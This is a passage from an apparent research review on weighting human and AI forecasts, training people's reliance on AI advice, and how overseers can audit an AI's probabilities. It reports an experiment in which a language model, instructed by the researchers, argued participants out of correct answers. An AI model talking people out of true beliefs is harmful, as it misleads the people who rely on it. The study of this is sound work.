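AI usually helped people, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, they would have done better to copy it. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. They cite a study of two tasks in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on both. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel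 reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone.

The bird result fits the formula, since a weaker partner improved a stronger one. The hotel result doesn't contradict it, because people may have known something useful about the reviews but given their own opinions far too much weight.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because the results varied enormously and almost none of the variation was due to chance. Most of the experiments were also about classifying or choosing things, not forecasting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most took place before today's leading language models existed and often used simple classifiers. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because luck partly determined which partner counted as the better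 one in each experiment.

Participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answers as they went along.

### Do people and AI make the same mistakes?

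Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, proved that a person who doesn't know how accurate an AI is can still be sure of benefiting from its forecasts if those forecasts have at least some known minimum relationship to the truth and the AI's errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed benefit requires a better AI, noisier human forecasts or both.

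They then measured the correlation on two sets of forecasts. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, the errors of GPT-5 and expert human forecasters had a correlation of 0.963. In the other set, people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, and the correlation was 0.216.

The correlation of 0.963 is a misleading guide to how much people can add, because Byun and Wilder measured errors against what happened, not against the true probabilities, which nobody knows. If an event with a 30 percent chance happens, everyone who said about 30 percent has a large error in the same direction. This shared luck raises the correlation, but it adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance, so it cancels out of the formula for the best weight. In the earlier example, the correlation between the AI's and the person's errors was 0.4. If luck added 0.15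 to each one's Brier score, the correlation measured against outcomes would be 0.94, but the best weight for the person's forecast would still be 0.20.

There may also be a mistake in the ForecastBench data. The human experts' average squared error was 0.514, about twice the error from always answering 50 percent. Superforecasters scored about 0.11 in another evaluation on the same benchmark. Telling GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast more than halved its error. Both results would make sense if some outcomes were recorded backwards.

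The social science experiments gave more believable results. People were more accurate than the model, with a mean squared error of 0.0104 compared with 0.0285. Recalibrating people's predictions halved their error to 0.0052, and adding the model's predictions then reduced it by only about 3 percent.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. This turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, they told GPT-5-mini to go against what typical forecasters would say about the social science experiments. Its own predictions became less accurate but, as the formula allows, adding them to the human ones now reduced the error by about 6 percent.

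A more direct test is to fit the weights to real forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a paper by the developers of an AI forecasting system, does this with prediction market prices as the human forecast. All scores are on the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

| Questions | AI alone | Market price alone | Combined | Weight on the market (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 forecasts on actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
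| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) |

On the actively traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. On the ForecastBench questions, the AI was more accurate than the price, and adding the price made its forecasts slightly worse. The second result is weak because, with only 76 questions, the best weight for the market price could be anywhere from zero to more than half. The first set is also smaller than it looks, because it covers 322 markets at five dates each.

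### Evidence that people count twice

People who see an AI's forecast before settling on their own have to judge how much of the AI's evidence is new to them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who skip this step and treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. They count shared evidence twice, as if one coup warning were two. Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect, and earlier experiments found it in people combining information from several sources.

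Suppose an analyst thinks an election is evenly balanced, then reads a poll that raises the incumbent's odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. An AI that has used only the same poll also forecasts 80 percent. If the analyst treats the AI's forecast as new evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If 80 percent was right, seeing the AI's forecast has worsened the analyst's expected Brier score by 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale.

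In the model, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has, and it changes as the AI improves.

| Overlap | Weak AI | Better AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI advice | Person with AI advice | AI alone |
| Medium | Person alone | Person with AI advice | AI alone |
| High | Person alone | Person alone or AI alone | AI alone |

When the overlap is high, advice never gives the best result, so the organisation should switch directly from the person to the AI once the AI is good enough. The last column depends on the assumption that people never get better at using advice. Amin and colleagues conclude that teaching them to do so could delay the point at which the AI should work alone.

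Correlation neglect also leads people to give a weaker forecaster too much weight. In the earlier example, someone who ignored the covariance would give the person a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.20, and the combination would still be slightly better than the AI alone. If the covariance were 0.9, the right weight would be only 0.07. A weight of 0.31 would then raise the variance to 1.08, making the combination less accurate than the AI alone.

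### Keeping the two judgments apart

Collecting the person's judgment before they see the AI's can avoid these problems. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version of this for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI each decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The paper compares this method with AI advice in ten existing datasets containing about 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and criminal rearrest.

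Independent judgments were more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27). People who received advice tended to stick to their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34 percent of the time, whereas the independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. Sticking to their answer helped when the AI was wrong, because they rejected its advice 80 percent of the time and the tiebreaker rejected it only 47 percent of the time. The independent method was more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than wrong in these disagreements.

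The independent method needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Part of its advantage may come from that extra opinion, since people who received advice decided alone. The advantage also depends on people having some skill. In a further comparison using the hotel reviews, where people also saw explanations of the AI's answers, unaided people were right only 51 percent of the time, and three of the seven kinds of explained advice beat the independent method.

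The method can also be more accurate than people who receive AI advice but less accurate than the AI alone. If everyone's errors are independent and the two people are each right 70 percent of the time, the method improves on the AI only if the AI is right less than about 84 percent of the time. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the method would be right 87 percent of the time, because a vote gives the people the same influence however much better the AI is.

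When forecasters give probabilities, an organisation can combine them with the AI's without a vote. It can have forecasters record their probabilities before they see the AI's, then combine the two using a weight based on past results. This has been tested less thoroughly, since only one of the ten datasets, on rearrest, involved predicting the future. Recording forecasts separately doesn't make their errors independent, because the person and the AI may have used the same news. But it lets the organisation measure how far the errors overlap, which it can't do once the AI has influenced the person's forecast.

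### What people may still know

In the venture tournament run by Csaszar and colleagues, combining separate human and AI judgments did not help. The best human's ranking of the projects had a correlation of 0.45 with the money raised, and the best model's had a correlation of 0.74. A simple combination of the two reached only 0.67 because it gave the human too much weight. These figures imply that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58 with each other, so even the best possible weight on the human, around 5 percent, would have added almost no accuracy.

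This was a hard setting for people, because everyone worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out the projects' names and the money raised so far. People couldn't visit a workshop or call a supplier, so they could add only a different interpretation of the same facts. The result is evidence against asking someone to second-guess a strong AI using the same information, but it doesn't show that people with more information couldn't help.

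Access to information can greatly improve a forecast. On 64 markets that were still open, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with internet search and 0.361 without it (lower is better). Someone who knows a relevant fact that isn't online may have a similar advantage over an AI that can search. Prediction markets reward people for using such knowledge, which may be why their prices are hard to beat. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average of several language models' forecasts had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market, even after the researchers allowed for the market's continuous updating. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 entries on ForecastBench and found that none had reliably beaten the market price it was given. Some of the traders who set those prices may now be using AI themselves.

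A fixed weight is a poor way to use private information. Suppose an AI gives a product a 70 percent chance of launching by June, and an employee who knows that the only supplier has gone bankrupt says 5 percent. With a weight of 0.20 on the employee, the combined forecast is still 57 percent. It would be better to tell the AI about the supplier, or let the employee overrule it when they can name a fact the AI wasn't given.

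People may also deserve more weight on unusual questions. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of systems that combine people and machines, concludes that human judgment remains critical where data are sparse or the situation is complex. Margondai and colleagues list unfamiliar problems among the areas where people keep an advantage. However, some of their evidence is out of date, including AI systems' low 2025 scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. The best AI forecasters now do about as well as skilled humans on tournament questions, many of which concern one-off events.

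A better-supported reason for caution is that weights fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. Byun and Wilder found that, for experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights fitted to other social science topics produced about six times as much error as weights fitted to immigration experiments. On several other topics, weights fitted elsewhere worked about as well as weights fitted to the topic itself. An organisation that fitted its weights to routine economic questions therefore has little basis for using them during a coup or a pandemic.

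The remaining argument for including people is that AI models may all make similar errors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research showing that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated. Suppose an organisation averages ten models, each with an error variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with each of the others. The average has a variance of 0.82, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.8. Adding the untrained person from the earlier example, whose covariance with each model is 0.6, would lower the variance to 0.79. But if the covariance between models were only 0.5, their average would have a variance of 0.55, and adding the same person would not reduce it.

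Adding a different AI may therefore provide the same benefit as adding a human, more cheaply. In the venture tournament, combining the best model with another strong one gave a correlation of 0.77, slightly higher than the best model alone, although the difference could easily be due to chance. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) examines the trade-off between choosing accurate models and choosing models with different errors. Its best combination of five forecasts included two from one model, one from each of three others and none from a fifth.

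Past scores may not reveal a failure that all the models share, especially if it affects only rare events. If every model is wrong about an unprecedented situation in the same way, their agreement will look like strong evidence. Even if the formula gives a person no weight on ordinary questions, they may be worth consulting in such cases, but only if they can recognise when the models are wrong.

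## Can people be trained to rely on AI forecasts appropriately?

Reliance is how far a person moves toward advice, and it is appropriate when the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. A person who can't tell an AI's good forecasts from its bad ones can only trust all of them, trust none, or guess. People can learn to tell them apart to some extent in the laboratory, mostly when they find out quickly whether the AI was right. There is much less evidence on whether a lesson in probability would help.

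### Four outcomes

When a person answers a yes-or-no question, sees that an AI answered differently and can then change their own answer, there are four possible outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) takes these outcomes from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, person wrong | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
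| Advice wrong, person right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Researchers usually report how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and how often they keep their own when the AI is wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the first rate was 34 percent and the second was 80 percent. Both rates are needed because someone who always switched would score 100 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second.

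The table leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. For example, two people could each end up agreeing with an AI on 90 of 100 questions. The first agreed with it on those 90 from the start and never changed an answer. The second initially disagreed on 30 and switched to the AI's answer on 20 of them. Only the second person relied on the AI, even though their final agreement rates are the same.

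*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used an older, looser definition of appropriate reliance, based only on the advice and the final answer. Under that definition, a person who already had the right answer and ignored the AI's matching advice counts as relying on the AI appropriately.

Probabilities need a different measure, because people can move part of the way:

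weight on the AI = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who starts at 40 percent, sees an AI forecast of 80 percent and settles on 60 percent has given the AI a weight of 0.5. If the person and the AI both start at 40 percent, the formula divides zero by zero, so this measure also fails when the two already agree.

A single outcome can't show whether 0.5 was the right weight. When a perfectly calibrated AI gives events a 70 percent chance, three in ten of them don't happen. Anyone who switched to "yes" on those events would count as over-reliant in the four-way table, even though they followed good advice. To judge reliance on forecasts, researchers need either many resolved questions or advice they know to be faulty. Most have instead used tasks with known answers, so the evidence below mostly concerns quizzes and classification.

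### Learning from feedback

An AI that is consistently overconfident can still be useful to someone who knows how much to discount its numbers. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people could learn how much to discount an AI's confidence. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer. The AI was right half the time, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of its confidence.

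| AI's stated confidence | Best rule | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for AI confidence that was too high or too low. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers in the early trials and 19 percent in the last ten. In those last ten trials, they also accepted 92 percent of its right answers. Reversed confidence, where the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44 percent of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 percent in each of the other groups. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence.

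Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation. If the AI states a confidence of c, the person's belief v that it is right follows

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each answer, people adjust both in proportion to how surprised they were. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.6 to about 2.8. On those figures, a stated confidence of 60 percent at first convinced people that the AI was about 70 percent likely to be right. By the end, they took it to mean about 32 percent.

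Participants mentally recalibrated the AI's confidence, and the experiment took about nine minutes. But the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner would have been correct 97 percent of the time. Forecasts are much harder to learn from. If events that an AI gives a 90 percent chance happen only 80 percent of the time, its user has to notice that one forecast in five fails instead of one in ten, and may wait months for the outcomes. Li and Steyvers did not test delayed feedback, or whether people could apply what they had learned to another task.

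Without feedback, people may not notice when an AI is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the third of four experiments, the advisor was a language model that argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt most sure of. The table shows how often it talked participants out of that answer.

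| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | People told the true answers | People not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who saw the true answers adjusted how much they relied on the assistant based on its record, while people who didn't see them made no significant adjustment. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the assistant persuaded 90 percent of people on a final question they were unsure about when its record was perfect, and 89 percent when it had made four errors. Afterwards, people rated the assistant with four errors as wrong somewhat more often than the one with a perfect record, but they had relied on both about equally.

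The feedback also had a drawback. Among people whose assistant had always been right, those who knew its record gave up a correct answer more often than those who didn't (67 percent compared with 38 percent). They had learned whom to trust, but this gives little help in spotting the one time a good adviser is wrong. A strong AI forecaster poses the same danger, since most of its errors will follow a run of successes.

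Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and most of their participants were psychology students, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The need for true answers is a more general result, and it is a problem for forecasters because their questions may take a year to resolve. Trainers could avoid the wait by having people practise on old questions, using forecasts the AI made before the outcomes were known.

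Another possibility is to use an AI's predictions as the feedback. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, people judged the chance that each cell in a series of images was a blast, a type of immature cell. They saw the true answer for the first 100, then an AI's prediction instead, and then judged 180 more with no feedback. According to the paper, even a miscalibrated AI improved people's calibration. The final test covered only people's own probabilities, so it did not measure how they used advice.

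### Base rates when the AI has its own

A lesson on base rates should help people notice when an AI predicts rare events too often. Von Felten and colleagues studied such an AI with 46 people in the United Kingdom, who decided whether imaginary patients with ambiguous symptoms had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

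Each person judged 60 cases with help from an AI whose training data were split equally among the three diseases, and 60 with help from one whose training data were about 90 percent dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

| | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 55% | 12% |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 42% | 25% |

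With the balanced AI, people were slightly more likely to follow good advice than bad. With the dengue-heavy AI, they mostly stopped following the advice, and they abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Von Felten and colleagues think people noticed the pattern in its errors and stopped trusting the rest of its advice.

The dengue-heavy AI still influenced them. Its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced AI's advice. Over the session, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice for a case, as if earlier advice had shaped their sense of how common dengue was. With the balanced AI, they diagnosed dengue less often as the session went on.

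The researchers found little neglect of base rates for dengue before people received any advice, because people chose it less often than a cold. But people still made roughly 63 diagnoses of dengue for every 100 of a cold, which is high for a disease with six local cases in Europe. The scoring is also flawed, because the researchers drew their cases from data in which the three diseases were equally common, regardless of the base rates in the instructions. A person who used the stated base rates to reject the AI's diagnosis of dengue would often have been marked as under-relying on the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the pattern of an AI's advice can change people's sense of what is common than that using base rates improves reliance.

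Someone trained to think about base rates could still compare how often an AI predicts an event with how often the event happens. If an AI predicts a coup in 10 percent of country-years and coups happen in only 2 percent, at most one in five of its warnings can be right. That is a reason to discount the warnings, but it doesn't show which of them to believe.

### Confidence in oneself

Whether people take an AI's advice depends on how sure they are of their own answer as well as on what they think of the AI. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argued that overconfident people dismiss good advice and underconfident people accept bad advice, so people whose confidence better matches their accuracy should make both mistakes less often. In the first of their three experiments, participants predicted strangers' incomes, and those whose confidence matched their accuracy less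 closely also relied on the AI less appropriately.

In the second, which involved no AI, the researchers tested three ways of improving people's confidence judgments against no intervention. "Think the opposite" asks people to consider why they might be wrong. "Thinking in bets" asks them to treat a decision as a wager, much like the equivalent bet in the course that Canadian analysts took. The third method gave people feedback on their calibration. Thinking the opposite and feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but the researchers did not report the same for betting. People found thinking the opposite more demanding and liked it less.

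In the third experiment, which again included AI advice, calibrating people's confidence improved their decisions. It made them less likely to reject good advice but no less likely to accept bad advice.

This is what we would expect if the methods mainly lowered people's confidence. Suppose a person feels 80 percent sure of answers that are right 60 percent of the time, and an AI gives a different answer with 75 percent confidence. Before training, the person keeps their own answer. After training, they feel 60 percent sure and switch, which helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. To avoid both rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice, they would have to recognize which of their own answers are more likely to be right, which calibration training rarely teaches.

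There seems to have been little direct follow-up. Later researchers have looked more at confidence in the AI, as Li and Steyvers did, or at how advice changes people's confidence in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In their second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive either a GPT-4 plan for two of four events or no AI advice. They had secretly removed several important steps from the AI's plans.

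People who saw the advice wrote more complete plans but included fewer of the missing steps (18 percent compared with 25). They also became more confident in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised people's self-confidence too, but the evidence is weak. Average self-confidence after the task did not differ between the groups (p = 0.999). The conclusion comes from a barely significant interaction (p = 0.042), which suggests that advice raised self-confidence among people who started out unsure and lowered it among people who started out sure. On the last event, which everyone planned alone, earlier advice made no difference to confidence.

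Jones and colleagues recorded a larger shift in their first experiment, where people's average confidence on the final question rose from 21 to 76 percent after talking to the assistant, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent. The researchers had picked questions on which people were especially unsure, so some rise in confidence was likely anyway. Even so, feeling surer after consulting an AI isn't evidence that a forecast has improved.

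### Other ways to improve reliance

Most attempts to improve reliance change how people receive advice rather than train them beforehand. In their review, Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with positive effects on appropriate reliance, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect. The count does not account for the size or quality of the studies, and some of the interventions are conditions that nobody would use to improve reliance, such as a harder task or a bad first impression of the AI.

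The more successful methods made people think before accepting an answer or gave them a second opinion. Explaining the AI's prediction with similar examples or a list of important factors had no clear effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. That last result is discouraging for forecasting, where the advice is itself a statement of uncertainty. But 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and about a third used a simulated AI, so experienced forecasters using a real AI might respond differently. The review does not list lessons in probability among the common interventions.

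Second opinions from similar AI systems can lead people to rely on them too much. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 percent of the time, on tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

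Knowing some probability could help people judge how much to trust AIs that agree. If three such AIs made independent errors and gave the same answer to a question where yes and no were equally likely beforehand, they would be right 93 percent of the time. The AIs in this experiment came from a single model trained on one set of data, so they probably shared some errors, and their agreement deserved less trust than the 93 percent figure suggests.

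### When people check an AI's answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether careful research protects people from bad advice. In the study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 percent of the questions.

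Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer when it was right and, to a lesser degree, when it was wrong. They then chose correctly 74 percent of the time, or 73 percent if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. Ten people who did their research without seeing an AI answer also chose correctly 73 percent of the time. Some of the freelancers earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, and they also became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

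Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer, although a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Suppose a person starts with a 75 percent chance that the AI is right, or odds of 3 to 1, and finds a web page that supports one of its claims. If they would find such a page 90 percent of the time when the AI's conclusion is right and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

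3 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 3.4

so the odds rise to 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77 percent. Several pages of this kind can feel like proof while adding very little.

A lesson in probability could teach people to ask how likely they would be to find the same evidence if the AI were wrong. It could also help them decide what to look up. For example, in one of the questions, two Lojban translations differed by a single word, so looking up that word was more useful than confirming the rest of the AI's explanation. The game that Morewedge and colleagues tested reduced confirmation bias on written problems for at least eight weeks, which is some reason to think people can learn such habits.

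But the lesson wouldn't teach anyone what the word meant, or which rule of evidence applied. There is also little sign that being good with numbers protects people. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 participants, numeracy correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.25) and did not predict performance in the main statistical models. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

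That experiment also tested a version of "think the opposite", in which half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. These participants were more accurate when the AI's answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and their Brier scores were about 14 percent worse. They had become less willing to believe the AI, which was right three times out of four. Teaching people to doubt an AI can therefore reduce over-reliance but still make their probability estimates worse.

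### The missing trial

No trial seems to have randomly assigned people to training in probability and then measured how they used AI forecasts. The idea that such training helps people rely on AI forecasts appropriately is an inference with five steps, each of which could fail.

1. Training makes people better forecasters. One project produced most of the evidence, and the benefit to newcomers is uncertain. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares 214 new forecasters whom the Good Judgment Project had assigned to probability training with 199 who had none. The trained forecasters' written explanations contained more statistical reasoning and more facts, but training did not reliably improve accuracy in this sample.
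2. Trained people know better when to doubt themselves. Calibration training often lowers confidence on every question, including those people would have got right.
3. This self-knowledge leads them to follow good advice and reject bad. Ma and colleagues came closest to testing this and found an improvement only in following good advice. Their methods also worked on confidence directly, which a general lesson in probability might not do.
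4. The improvement lasts and applies to real forecasts. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted their reliance only when they saw the true answers straight away, and Li and Steyvers tested people only within a single session.
5. Better reliance makes the final forecast more accurate than the AI's own. With the best AI forecasters, the most appropriate response may often be to leave the forecast alone.

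The third step is the weakest, because the closest evidence supports only half of it. Researchers could test it without waiting to see whether the forecasts come true. They could train a random half of their participants, record everyone's own probabilities, and then show everyone AI forecasts, some deliberately based on a bad reference class. If training works, trained people should give the faulty forecasts less weight than untrained people do, and the sound ones at least as much.

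## How an overseer can check an AI's probabilities

Even if an AI's forecasts are usually best left unadjusted, someone has to check whether this is true of a particular AI. Forecaster training teaches skills that can help an overseer, meaning anyone who decides whether to act on the forecasts, do this. These include reading a calibration curve, finding a base rate and spotting probabilities that contradict each other. Training is less useful for judging by feel how far to trust an 80 percent forecast, and a written record and a short formula work better for that.

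### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

The simplest check is to collect every question to which the AI gave about 80 percent and count how many of the events happened. If only 70 percent did, the AI may be overconfident, or it may have been unlucky. Suppose the overseer wants a test that wrongly accuses a well-calibrated AI only 5 percent of the time, and that has an 80 percent chance of catching an AI whose true rate is 70 percent. The number of resolved questions needed is

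n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² = (1.169 / 0.1)² ≈ 137

where 1.96 sets the rate of false accusations and 0.84 sets the chance of catching a real error. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single question at each rate.

| Stated probability | True rate | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 75% | about 530 |
| 90% | 80% | about 85 |
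| 95% | 90% | about 185 |
| 2% | 4% | about 480 |

The AI must have given a probability of about 80 percent on all 137 questions. If it spreads its forecasts evenly over ten probability levels, the overseer needs about 1,370 questions to check each level this closely. Nobody can keep track of that many forecasts in their head, which is one reason to use a written record instead of relying on an impression.

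Large errors show up much sooner. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chances of solving each of 87 mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62 percent, but it solved only nine conjectures, or 10 percent. Its Brier score, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1, was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50 percent. The estimates were still informative, since a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. With hindsight, grouping the estimates into bands and replacing each estimate with the share solved in its band would have cut the Brier score to about 0.083.

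### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

An overseer may also want to know whether a new AI is better than the old one, or than the staff. Let b and p be two forecasts of the same event, and let x be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between their Brier scores is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p)

Only the last term depends on what happens. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use this to show that, for an event with a true probability of q, the difference has a standard deviation of 2 × |b − p| × √(q(1 − q)). When q is near 50 percent, that is simply the distance between the two forecasts. Two forecasters who typically disagree by 15 points therefore have score differences with a standard deviation of about 0.15 per question. Detecting an average gap of 0.01 between them takes

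n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42² = 1,764

or about 1,760 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give 1,392 because they test only whether one particular forecaster is better, not whether either is. A gap of 0.02 needs a quarter as many questions.

The overseer needs far fewer questions if both forecasters answer the same ones. If they answered different questions, and each forecaster's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the overseer would need about 6,300 questions from each.

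Most published comparisons are far smaller than this. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points over 99 questions. The interval around that lead implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the true gap were 1.25 points, confirming it would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 such tournaments. The summer lead of 0.26 points that Wilson reported would take more than a thousand. With a few months of results, an overseer can rule out a bad AI but has little basis for choosing between two good ones.

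### Correcting the probabilities with a formula

Once a record shows that an AI is overconfident, a formula can correct its future forecasts. The usual one, Platt scaling, works on odds:

corrected odds = c × (stated odds)^a

If a is less than 1, the formula pulls forecasts towards 50 percent, and if a is more than 1, it pushes them away. The multiplier c raises or lowers all the forecasts. With a = 0.6 and c = 1, a forecast of 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 70 percent, and a forecast of 90 percent becomes 79 percent. A statistician picks the values of a and c that best fit past outcomes.

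Recalibrating a model's probabilities can make them much more accurate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models and tested each correction on cases not used to fit it. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without special training in the task, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the three with it. The models' ranking of the cases hardly changed. After correction, the best specially trained model was still ahead, with a score of 0.171 compared with 0.200 for Claude Opus 5.

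Testing on new cases is essential but easy to get wrong. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that its own results may look too good because forecasts of the same question, made on different dates, could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. The safest approach is to imitate real use by fitting each correction only to outcomes already known when the forecast was made, as *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does.

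A correction can also stop working when the model changes. Suppose an overseer has learned to lower an AI's 80 percent forecasts to 70 percent, and the supplier then releases a version whose 80 percent forecasts come true 80 percent of the time. The old correction raises the calibration error on those questions from 0 to 0.01. If the new version is instead too cautious, and the events happen 90 percent of the time, the correction raises the error from 0.01 to 0.04.

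A correction that improves one system's forecasts can harm another's. *AIA Forecaster* found that its system's forecasts were too cautious, and that pushing them towards 0 or 100 percent made them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed correction of this kind on a different set of forecasts, raising the odds to the power √3, which turns 70 percent into 81. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. An overseer should therefore keep a separate record for each version of a model, and use a new version's forecasts uncorrected until it has a record of its own.

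A change in the questions causes the same problem. An AI may overestimate the chance of coups and underestimate the chance of interest-rate rises, and a single correction curve fitted to both would then be wrong for each. But fitting a separate curve to every subject leaves too few questions for each curve. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* therefore mixes each subject's curve with the curve for all questions. The subject's curve gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of past outcomes in that subject, so it counts for one sixth after ten outcomes and half after fifty.

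### Checking forecasts before anyone knows the outcome

An overseer can't yet compare an AI's forecasts for 2035 with outcomes, but can check whether its probabilities are coherent, meaning that they could all be right at once. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent, and a longer deadline can't make an event less likely. If an AI gives a coup a 12 percent chance by 2030 and a 9 percent chance by 2035, at least one of the two figures is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. The overseer needs to ask each question in a fresh session, because an AI that can see its earlier answer may just match it.

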